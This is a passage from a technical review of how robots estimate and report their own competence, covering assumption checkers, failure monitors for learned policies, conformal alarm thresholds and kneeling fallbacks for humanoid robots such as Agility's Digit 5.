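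The worst result came from a change that the checkers did detect. The researchers gave the maze robot a wheel fault so severe that it drove in circles. The drift setting was 4.5, while the largest in past runs was 2. The number of violated assumptions rose, but the software still forecast that the robot would arrive on time, and the forecast began to fall only much later.

The yes-or-no checkers probably contributed to this. A robot that drifts slightly and one that goes in circles both fail the test for driving straight, so the software may have matched the damaged robot to past runs in which it drifted but still arrived. The forecast would not have revealed a poor match either, because the software scales the weights of the 15 past moments to add up to 1 no matter how much they differ from the present. The second-level model's measure of distance might help, but only if the checkers record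 how far the robot drifts as well as whether it drifts.

Progress checkers are therefore a useful backup when the list of assumptions is incomplete, but they are slow. Waiting 30 seconds is acceptable when a robot is arranging blocks, but not when a drone is falling. They also miss harm that does not delay the task, such as a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian while it pulls over to the kerb.

A longer list of assumptions would catch more changes, but writing it takes a lot of work. The maze robot's mapping, planning and driving took about 1,100 lines of code, and AAT took more than 2,700. Some of the checkers were redundant, and the camera checkers alone gave good forecasts early in the maze runs. Redundant checkers can still be useful, though. In one Sawyer run, a slight change in lighting set off the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table, but other checkers confirmed that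 all the blocks were visible. The forecast stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

AAT also requires that an engineer be able to list the assumptions behind a robot's program. A learned policy has few assumptions that anyone could write down, which is one reason researchers look for warning signals inside the network instead.

### Separate factors and changes of configuration

A single probability does not tell an operator what is wrong. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, reports five factors separately:

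- **Outcome assessment:** how well the task is likely to turn out, compared with a standard the user sets.
- **Solver quality:** how good the robot's plan is, given that it had limited time to compute it.
- **Model quality:** how accurately the robot's model represents the situation. Earlier papers call this model validity.
- **Alignment quality:** how well the robot's version of the task matches what the user wants.
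- **Past experience:** how the robot has done on similar tasks.

Separating the factors is useful because one can be high for a bad reason. In the first section's example, a technician fitted a long tool to a robot arm without updating the settings. To assess the outcome, the software would simulate the task many times using the old gripper's weight and length. Every simulation might succeed, and the robot would report high confidence. The warning would have to come from the model quality factor. But Israelsen and colleagues work out detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They discuss the other three factors, including model quality, as remaining challenges, so FaMSeC does not yet have a complete way to warn about a changed body.

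*ROSA* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2025) has the robot change what it is doing without first forecasting whether it will succeed. ROSA is a database that lists a robot's possible actions, the functions each action requires, and the alternative sets of parts and programs that can provide each function. Engineers attach constraints to these entries, such as a minimum battery level. When a measurement violates a constraint or a component fails, fixed rules determine which entries are no longer usable.

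ROSA's response depends on how much of its ability the robot has lost. In a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, cloudy water rules out searching from high above the seabed, so ROSA selects a lower search altitude. If no setting of a program works, ROSA looks for another program that does the same job. If none exists, the action is impossible and the planner has to choose a different action. For example, a sudden drop in battery level makes the vehicle abandon its inspection and recharge.

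AAT could give an operator an estimate that the inspection has a 30% chance of success, while ROSA could send the vehicle to recharge without estimating any probability. ROSA is more practical when engineers know the limits and the alternatives in advance. Like AAT, though, it depends on a written list. If a weed wraps around the vehicle and slows it down, and no entry mentions speed, the slowdown won't trigger a change.

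### Reporting limits to people

A forecast can also help the person who supervises the robot. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested this online with 155 people in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022). Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid containing craters, which ended the task, and debris, which made the robot swerve when it drove itself. Participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive, or abort at any time. Driving by hand gradually reduced their bonus, and losing the robot removed all of it.

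Before some tasks, the robot reported its FaMSeC outcome assessment in words, from "very bad" to "very good". The reports were based on 100 simulations of the task for some participants and were random for others. Some robots drove well, and others made a random move about half the time.

Participants lost the robot significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. The paper calls the effect moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic and sample size give about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. Aborting a hopeless task is often right, but it means that some of the fall in failures came from aborted tasks rather than successes.

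Trust barely changed with the reports. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher, but both differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). They trusted the robot much more when it drove well. Average trust may be the wrong measure, because an accurate report should lower trust in a robot that drives badly. A better measure is whether people take over when the robot is likely to fail, and participants did drive more themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad".

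However, people followed the robot's self-assessments even when these were random. If people follow them whether or not they are accurate, a badly calibrated self-assessment can do more harm than none.

The simulation-based reports may also have been too optimistic for the bad drivers, the robots that made random moves. The paper describes simulating the normal driving policy and mentions no separate simulation for these robots. If there was none, their self-model was miscalibrated and participants received inaccurate reports. This condition was the closest the experiment came to a robot whose abilities had changed, but the published results do not show how participants fared in it. Conlon and colleagues do warn that a report made before a long task can go out of date.

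### Language models and a robot's stated limits

Engineers increasingly use language models to plan a robot's tasks. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that these models lack calibrated knowledge of the robot's reach, gripper or workspace, so they may plan to put an object somewhere sensible but out of the arm's reach. The simplest remedy is to include these limits in the model's instructions.

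*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits. In one example, the model is told that each arm can lift 10 kg, that it must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and that it cannot lift anything heavier. It must then point to the objects in a picture that meet these limits. This requires estimating each object's weight by eye, which can't be done reliably for a closed box.

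*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that no model tested on the benchmark reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. The test covered models available in September 2025, and newer ones do better. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Google's model followed physical constraints more closely when it reasoned before answering. Google announced significant further gains in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* in July 2026.

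Engineers can also enforce a limit outside the model. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a framework for testing language models on real robots, includes a guard that trims any command outside the arms' operating range. This is more dependable than relying on the model to apply the limit, but both methods work only if the limit is up to date. If a hot motor can now lift only 6 kg, a planner that uses the old 10 kg limit can still overload it.

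A model therefore also has to notice when its actions stop working. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used multimodal models on simulated household tasks in which some actions failed or earlier progress was undone. In a task such as putting a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is a regression. After each action, the model reported what had changed, which goals it had met and how likely it was to be right.

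The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed regressions. They were generally overconfident, and they overestimated their progress more as the task went on, even though their forecasts of the final result improved. Poor visual perception is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models received a written list of visible objects and their states with each image, and most of the disruptions appeared in that list. Their confidence was still somewhat higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so recalibration might help, as it did for the Sawyer arm.

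Another approach is to tell the model which facts about the robot are unknown. Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026), in *iAm.md*, generate a text file that describes a robot's joints, sensors and software and marks anything they cannot establish as unknown. According to the file for their simulated TIAGo robot, a successful gripper command means only that the fingers moved as requested. The file marks as unknown whether the robot is still holding the object, because none of the robot's sensors can detect this.

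With this file, an AI agent took 50 minutes to write a working program for picking up a can and putting it on a sofa. Without it, the same agent had not finished after 110 minutes. The agent grasped the can in 4 of 10 attempts with the file and in 0 of 19 without it. Each condition had only one run, and the file contained much more than a list of unknowns, so the experiment does not show how much that list helped. Guarino and colleagues generated the file once for each robot set-up and did not test what happens if the robot later changes.

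## Failure alarms for learned robot policies

A learned policy has no written list of assumptions to check, so a monitor has to use data recorded while the policy runs: the input camera images, the numbers inside the network (its internal features) and the output commands.

A failure monitor runs beside the policy, repeatedly calculates a failure score and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Several monitors catch most failures on robots and tasks like those they learned from, and most add only a few milliseconds of computing time. There is much less evidence that they work on a robot whose body has changed.

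### Comparing one plan with the next

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a 2024 system with two ideas that later monitors reuse. One is to check whether successive plans agree. A policy might predict 20 commands, carry out the first 10 and then predict 20 more from a new image. The last 10 commands of the old plan and the first 10 of the new one cover the same moments, and they usually match when a task is going well. Sentinel checks this with a test called STAC, which has the policy generate many alternative plans at each prediction and statistically compares the old set with the new one.

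Sentinel's other monitor is meant to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress on its task. A vision-language model judges from video of the run whether the task is progressing. Neither monitor needs recordings of failures. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks, such as closing a box, and on a real robot tucking in a chair.

STAC is slow because the policy has to plan many times. In a timing test in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), it raised the time per planning step from 67 to 224 milliseconds. Its performance can also vary widely between tasks. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) ran STAC on recordings of the policy X-VLA doing six tasks with a real robot arm. STAC caught every failure on one task and none on the other five.

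*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated planning by using only the commands the policy already sends, which it reduces to two numbers. One is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two plans. The other is the overall size of the new commands, since unusually large corrections often come before a failure. A small network with a memory of the run so far estimates the chance of failure from these numbers. It learns from up to 50 recorded runs per task, some successful and some failed.

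ActProbe also relies on a written description of the task. On simulated coffee-making tasks, its area under the ROC curve for the first quarter of each run was 0.82 with the right description, 0.63 with none and 0.40 (worse than random guessing) with a description from an unrelated type of task. Across the nine main tests, the first-quarter scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, so the commands contain some early evidence of failure.

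VLA-FAIL compares single plans too, but divides the disagreement by how far the hand is about to move. For one direction of movement, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i^{\text{old}} - a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

where $a_i^{\text{old}}$ and $a_i^{\text{new}}$ are the hand positions in the two plans, $n$ is the number of overlapping steps and $v$ is the range of positions in that part of the new plan. Suppose the old plan puts the hand at 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new one at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and the new plan covers 2 cm, so the score is 0.5. The same 1 cm difference during a 20 cm sweep would score only 0.05. A small disagreement matters more when the robot is doing something delicate.

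Policies sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so VLA-FAIL smooths this score by adding 0.1 times the latest value to 0.9 times the previous average. This reduces false alarms but makes the test slower to respond to sudden changes. If the disagreement jumps to a new level, the smoothed score takes about seven planning steps to get halfway there.

### Reading the network's internal features

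A policy can also fail while its plans agree perfectly, for example by repeating the same useless grasp. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small network to distinguish successful runs from failed ones using the policy's internal features. The policy already computes these features, so the extra computation is negligible, but the engineer needs access to the policy's internals.

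In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object to SAFE's training labels, which mark every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as a failure too. Liu and colleagues tried labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed run. A version of SAFE trained on these labels raised its alarm after 64% of the run on average instead of 93%, counting each missed failure as 100%. But its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) fell from 80% to 69%.

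Collecting failure data can be expensive or dangerous. In *Can we detect failures without failure data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced FAIL-Detect, which doesn't need any. Its best-performing version trains a network to turn data from successful runs into random noise. In unusual situations, the network produces a noise vector that is longer than normal, and the vector's length is the failure score.

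VLA-FAIL's second test does something similar with simpler mathematics. Before the robot starts work, the software runs the policy on its training data and records the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the features $f$ in its last layer. During a run it calculates

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight when the feature normally varies less. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and both are now 0.5 away from their averages. The first adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25.

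VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either its plan comparison or its feature test crosses its threshold. Results on real robots show why it needs both. When the policy π0.5 stacked blocks, the plan comparison caught 82% of failures and the feature test caught 3%. With X-VLA on a drawer task, the plan comparison caught 40% and the feature test caught 96%.

Together, the two tests caught 52 to 100% of X-VLA's failures, depending on the task, with false alarms on 0 to 17% of successful runs. For π0.5, they caught 33 to 89% on five tasks, with false alarms on 0 to 33%. These ranges leave out π0.5's sixth task because its published figures are identical to X-VLA's, probably by mistake. Some of the rates depend on very few runs. For example, X-VLA almost always failed at stacking a T-shaped object, so the 0% false alarm rate on that task seems to come from a single successful run.

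Unfamiliar features do not always mean failure, because a robot succeeding at something new can look as unusual as one that is failing. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested FAIL-Detect on simulated tasks with π0.5. FAIL-Detect's area under the ROC curve was 0.90 when its training included the tasks and 0.63 when it did not. The same problem could arise when a robot is working well with a tool it has just received.

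### Estimating progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor, Progress Probes, returns to Sentinel's idea of judging progress, without a second large model. They found that a weighted sum of π0.5's internal features gives a good estimate of how much of the task remains. To find the weights, they used 300 successful demonstrations and labelled each moment with the share of time left, which requires no human judgement. The failure score is the gap between the estimate and a normal schedule:

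$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the estimated share of the task remaining at time $t$, and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, 40% of the task should remain after 12 seconds. An estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3.

This score has a built-in delay. The estimate starts near 100% and should not go much higher, so the gap can hardly exceed the share of the normal run time that has passed. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor can raise almost no alarms in the first fifth of that time. It would also miss a collision that doesn't put the robot behind schedule.

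The next table shows results from 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, with every monitor set to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it further on the same successful and failed runs that were used to train SAFE.

| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average share of run elapsed at the alarm |
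|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, no memory | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, further trained | 34% | 72% | 56% |

Progress Probes caught somewhat fewer failures than the others but needed no failed runs. Robometer takes 550 milliseconds per check, about 20,000 times as long as Progress Probes. That is a lot of computation for a modest advantage, although an operator who already has a spare processor might accept it.

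On a real Franka arm, the results depended heavily on the task. Progress Probes scored 0.92 at telling good moments from bad ones when the arm moved an open bag of sweets. When the arm poured coffee beans, the score was 0.26, much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small to affect the features. However, the pouring score was 0.84 when training excluded that task. With only 20 runs per task, such a large difference makes both pouring scores hard to trust.

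### Predicting what a command will lead to

ReAP checks a command before the robot carries it out. Its detector estimates from the latest camera images how much the scene resembles a failing run. Its predictor uses the current images and the next few commands to predict the detector's internal description of the scene after those commands. The detector then scores this prediction as if it came from a real image. Both parts learn from successful and failed runs, and either can raise an alarm.

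The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues gave it commands from a different run of the same task, so the commands do contribute. But looking further ahead did not produce earlier warnings. With the policy π0, predicting ten control steps ahead gave alarms at almost the same time as predicting one step ahead, and predicting 30 steps ahead gave slightly later ones. The predictor may be useful mainly because it recognises commands that are wrong for the present scene, rather than because it foresees accidents.

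On a real two-armed robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 runs per task. Each task had a separately trained monitor.

The table compares what the monitors need. The computing times come from different processors, so small differences mean little.

| Monitor | What it uses | What it learns from | Added time per check | Real-robot evidence |
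|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | Many alternative plans | No failures needed | 157 ms | Chair task; later re-tests |
| SAFE | Internal features | Successes and failures | Under 1 ms | Re-tests on three set-ups |
| FAIL-Detect | Images or internal features | Successes | About 10 ms | Re-tests on two set-ups |
| ActProbe | Commands, task description | Successes and failures | About 3 ms | 24 recorded runs |
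| VLA-FAIL | Commands, internal features | The policy's training data | 1 to 3 ms | Six tasks, two policies |
| Progress Probes | Internal features | Successes | 0.03 ms | Six tasks, 120 runs |
| ReAP | Images, commands | Successes and failures | 10 ms (images), 14 ms (commands) | Three tasks, 120 runs |

### Choosing the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. For example, an engineer might record 99 successful runs that the monitor did not train on, take the highest failure score from each and sort the 99 scores. To allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the engineer would set the threshold at the 90th smallest score.

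If the next successful run is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10%. In general, with $n$ calibration runs and a permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

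and the brackets mean rounding up.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 5 and 17%. Smaller sets give a less reliable threshold. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and a limit of 5%, for which the formula gives the 20th smallest score, which is the highest. A single odd run can then raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses most failures, and they say this explains some of the low detection rates in their tests.

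Combining monitors also loosens the limit on false alarms. ReAP has two parts, so if each is allowed false alarms on up to 15% of successful runs, the pair can give them on up to 30%. In one test at this setting, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures by the policy OpenVLA and gave false alarms on 21 of 75 successes (28%). With another policy, π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and gave false alarms on 3 of 90 successes (3%).

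Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores can rise naturally when the robot grasps something. This is safe only if the calibration covers the whole run. If an engineer allows a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent moments, about 18% of successful runs will set off the alarm. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of calibration for ReAP's detector on OpenVLA, setting each moment's threshold separately gave much earlier alarms but a balanced accuracy of 62% instead of 74%.

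Conformal calibration can limit false alarms, but it does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false ones. A low rate of false alarms also does not mean that most alarms are right. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successes. The monitor will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If about seven in ten alarms are false, an operator may well start to ignore them.

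### Warnings and late reports

An alarm can prevent damage if it comes before the robot touches anything, but after a plate has broken, it can only stop the robot from making things worse. Detection rates usually count both alarms as successes, so a monitor can score well even if it only detects failures after they have happened.

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark roughly when each failed run began to go wrong. The table shows their results for π0 on ten long simulated tasks, averaged over false alarm limits from 5 to 25%. The false alarm rates are calculated from their published accuracy and detection figures. The times are based on the usual 20 control steps per second and exclude missed failures. Diff-DAgger is an older method that measures how uncertain the policy is about its commands.

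| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 3.2 s before the failure began |
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 2.0 s before |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 1.2 s before |
| SAFE, no memory | 84% | 11% | 0.5 s after |
| FAIL-Detect | 84% | 12% | 2.6 s after |

The two earliest monitors were nearly useless here. They raised alarms on most runs, successful or not, so their alarms naturally came before most failures. Their false alarm rates were far above the permitted 5 to 25%, perhaps largely because the comparison allowed a separate threshold for each moment.

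ReAP's average lead of 1.2 seconds before failure is more convincing because it came with few false alarms. With OpenVLA, ReAP's average lead was about 2.2 seconds, but it raised false alarms on 27% of successful runs. These results are the best evidence here of warning before a failure, though ReAP's own developers produced them in simulation, using approximate labels. Because the leads are averages, some alarms still came late.

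A failure may start well before contact, as when a hand drifts off course and later hits a glass, or involve no contact at all, as when the hand misses the glass. ContactGuard (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on contact. According to Liu and colleagues, after the command to close the gripper, the system predicts the state after contact and scores that prediction before the fingers reach the object. The calculation takes about 19 milliseconds.

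The other 2026 papers show less about timing. Huang and colleagues state that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure is visible, and its scores from the first quarter of a run support this, but they do not mark when failures start and measure how much earlier the alarms come. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked when failures began but report alarm times only as a share of the run. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark a start, arguing that any choice would be arbitrary when a policy can drop an object and try again. This is reasonable for scoring a monitor, but it leaves operators without an estimate of how long they have to react.

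The real-robot tests of ReAP and ActProbe also did not measure whether a warning prevents harm. ReAP recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, and Huang and colleagues ran ActProbe on recordings afterwards.

### When the scene changes during a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how policies themselves cope with a sudden change. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair start identically and use the same commands until the hand gets close to an object. Then, in one run, the object or its destination moves, the camera shifts, noise appears in the images, an obstacle appears, or the lighting, background or clutter changes. The other run continues as before, so the comparison separates the effect of the change from mistakes the policy would have made anyway.

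All 14 policies did worse after a change, by 11 to 26 percentage points. Moving the object or destination and disturbing the camera did the most harm. One policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% success to 0.3% when noise appeared in its images. How often the policies generated new plans affected the results, but at every interval tested they did worse with a change than without one.

The most successful policy, MolmoAct2, completed 6,427 of the 8,000 runs without a change. With the change, it failed 1,336 of those 6,427 runs and still completed the other 5,091, or about 79%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change would therefore have raised false alarms in those 5,091 runs.

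LIBERO-MAX also shows a delay that a monitor's computing time doesn't include. After the scene changes, a policy that works in chunks may carry out several more commands from its old plan before it uses a new image. A monitor that compares plans has to wait for the next one. If that takes 0.8 seconds, as in the earlier Cosmos-Policy example, it matters little whether the monitor needs 3 milliseconds or 30. ReAP's detector avoids this delay by checking new images without waiting for the policy.

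None of the eight changes in LIBERO-MAX affects the robot's body, and Zhang and colleagues tested policies, not failure alarms. A similar paired test that adds a load or weakens a joint halfway through would show much more directly whether these monitors can detect a change in the robot's abilities.

### What remains of the guarantee when the robot changes

The conformal limit on false alarms holds only if the next successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, as Park and colleagues note. This means that shuffling the new run in among the old ones should make no statistical difference. A longer tool, a worn joint or a slippery floor breaks this assumption.

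The false alarm rate can then move either way. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a bell curve, and the engineer has set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms. If a new tool raises all of these scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to about 39%. If it lowers them by the same amount, the rate falls to about 1%, but the monitor may now miss failures too.

ActProbe's threshold transferred poorly in a real-robot test. Huang and colleagues trained the monitor and set its threshold on a simulated Franka arm, then applied both unchanged to a Unitree G1-D humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, about what random guessing would achieve. The researchers present this as a successful transfer because SAFE classified only 5 correctly and a version of STAC only 1. The robot's body and the objects changed along with the move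 from simulation to reality, so the test does not isolate the effect of the body, but it gives no support for relying on the old threshold.

Some changes in the robot's body may hardly affect the scores at first. In CAPABLE's example of a stalled motor, the policy keeps sending commands suited to a healthy arm. Successive plans could still agree, so a monitor that uses only commands might miss the fault. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures where both the features and the plans stay consistent. Progress Probes might eventually catch the stalled arm because the task falls behind schedule.

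ReAP's predictor learned what commands do on the robot that supplied its training runs, so it is itself a self-model and can become miscalibrated. If a heavy load makes the arm sag, ReAP will keep scoring predicted futures in which it does not sag. Its detector can still respond once the images look bad enough. Comparing each prediction with the image that follows would directly measure the mismatch between command and response, but ReAP does not do this.

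RAPT (Munn and colleagues, 2026), a monitor designed for walking humanoids, predicts the robot's next position readings from its past readings and commands, and treats a large error as a sign of failure. When Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to a real arm, it did somewhat worse than VLA-FAIL on average over four tasks. But the failures in those tasks apparently came from the policy and not from changes to the arm, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well RAPT detects such changes, for which its signal should be most useful. An engineer who expects both policy failures and changes to the robot would do well to run a mismatch check like RAPT's alongside a monitor of the policy, and to allow for the extra false alarms.

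Setting a new threshold after a change can restore the limit on false alarms without restoring the monitor's ability to detect failures. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven tasks and used it on three others, setting new thresholds with successful runs of the new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was still only 68%, compared with 77% in the main test.

New thresholds also require successful runs under the new conditions. By the formula above, a 10% limit needs at least 9 runs and a 1% limit at least 99. In a factory with a fixed set of tools, an engineer can record these runs in advance and store a threshold for each tool. A robot whose joint has just jammed has no such runs, and would have to repeat the task with the damaged arm to collect them.

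## Humanoid robots and safe fallback when switching off causes a fall

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safe to do next. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is, and once its brakes are on it no longer needs power. A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in Machine Design by the safety company FORT Robotics, argues that the usual safety methods for fixed robots are not enough here.

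IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has come to rest. All three have much the same result on an arm with good brakes. But a standing humanoid falls after a category 0 stop, and also at the end of a category 1 stop unless it has first reached a posture it can hold without power.

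### What a fall costs

Digit 5, a humanoid that the Oregon company Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to a Russian news report, Фокин (2026), in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*. Suppose it tips over like a rigid pole of length $L$ with its weight spread evenly. Its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.81} \approx 7.3 \text{ m/s}$$

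The fall releases about 1,150 joules, as much as dropping the whole robot from 0.9 m. Starting from a lean of 2°, the robot takes about 1.6 seconds to fall. A real robot's knees would buckle and change the path of the fall, but it could land on anyone standing within about 1.8 m.

Falls can damage the robot, as in two accidents reported in China. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid practising for a race in Beijing in August 2026. The robot ran past the finish into a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks flew from its hip. Landymore could not independently confirm that the video is genuine. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou on 22 October, one day after the company unveiled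 it. Nobody has established a cause for either fall, so we don't know whether a better fallback would have helped.

### How Agility arrived at kneeling

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the history of the company's emergency stops. The third generation of Digit had only a remote stop button. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot to protect people, but the robot fell when it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard.

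Agility next gave Digit a dedicated safety computer, which can intervene when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop. The heise online article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. This is much better than cutting the power immediately, but until it stops, the robot still depends on its balance software, leg motors and battery. If one of these caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway. Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

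Digit 5 is supposed to work without them. Agility calls this cooperative safety, meaning that robots and people share a space at a safe distance. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company's announcement that the robot will "continuously monitor for people" and respond by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects.

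The announced trigger for kneeling is therefore a person nearby, rather than a fault in the robot. The robot probably kneels because it can fall from standing if a motor, the battery or the balance software fails, whereas on its knees it would probably stay in place if any of these failed or its power were cut.

### How long does it take?

Agility's safety account gives neither the distance at which the robot kneels nor the time it needs. Both matter, because the person keeps walking. Safety engineers commonly assume an approach speed of 1.6 m/s. If the robot needs a time $t_{\text{detect}}$ to recognise the person and $t_{\text{kneel}}$ to get down, the person comes closer by

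$$d = 1.6\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{kneel}})$$

If detection takes 0.2 seconds and kneeling takes 1 second, an approaching person covers 1.9 m before the robot has knelt. If kneeling takes 3 seconds, the person covers 5.1 m. Any distance the robot itself travels must be added. At a blind corner the robot may first see someone 2 m away, which would be enough for the 1-second kneel but far too little for the 3-second one.

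Sensors elsewhere in the building could help at corners. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT on systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A camera that sees both sides of a corner could let the robot start kneeling several seconds earlier. But the robot would again depend on an outside connection, which is how the earlier safety controller failed, so it would have to slow down near corners whenever the connection dropped.

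### Who has assessed it?

The outside inspections announced so far cover only parts of the system. NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer helps Digit 5 detect people. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics*, lists the testing company TÜV Rheinland as inspecting that computer and the software and sensor connections around it. The robot needs a sound computer, but this inspection cannot establish that a 129 kg robot can lower itself to the ground in time.

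Agility will also join an NVIDIA inspection programme that will compare Agility's software, computing and cybersecurity with several general standards, according to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. NVIDIA (2026) says the programme's laboratory is meant to help partners prepare for certification by others. NVIDIA has invested in Agility, so its opinion would not be fully independent.

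Agility's claims about cooperative safety vary. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, its chief executive says "we have solved it". The June 2026 announcement of Agility's stock market listing, carried by I-Connect007, says only that Digit 5 is "designed to be" the first cooperatively safe humanoid. On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* still described the robot as in development.

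*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. That is a lot for a humanoid, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about safety around people. Even 65,000 hours among people without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours (the usual estimate is 3 divided by the number of hours). Robot safety functions are commonly built to performance level d of ISO 13849, one of the standards in NVIDIA's programme, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Proving this by experience alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, so assessors have to examine the design.

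Agility says it tested Digit 5's balance by abruptly removing the floor from under it, and that the robot took one corrective step and kept hold of its load, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026). This is encouraging, but a robot that recovers from one such disturbance can still have trouble with a wet floor or a weak knee.

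### A capable controller with a simple backup

Agility's onboard safety computer resembles a general design known as Simplex, or runtime assurance, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747's controller.

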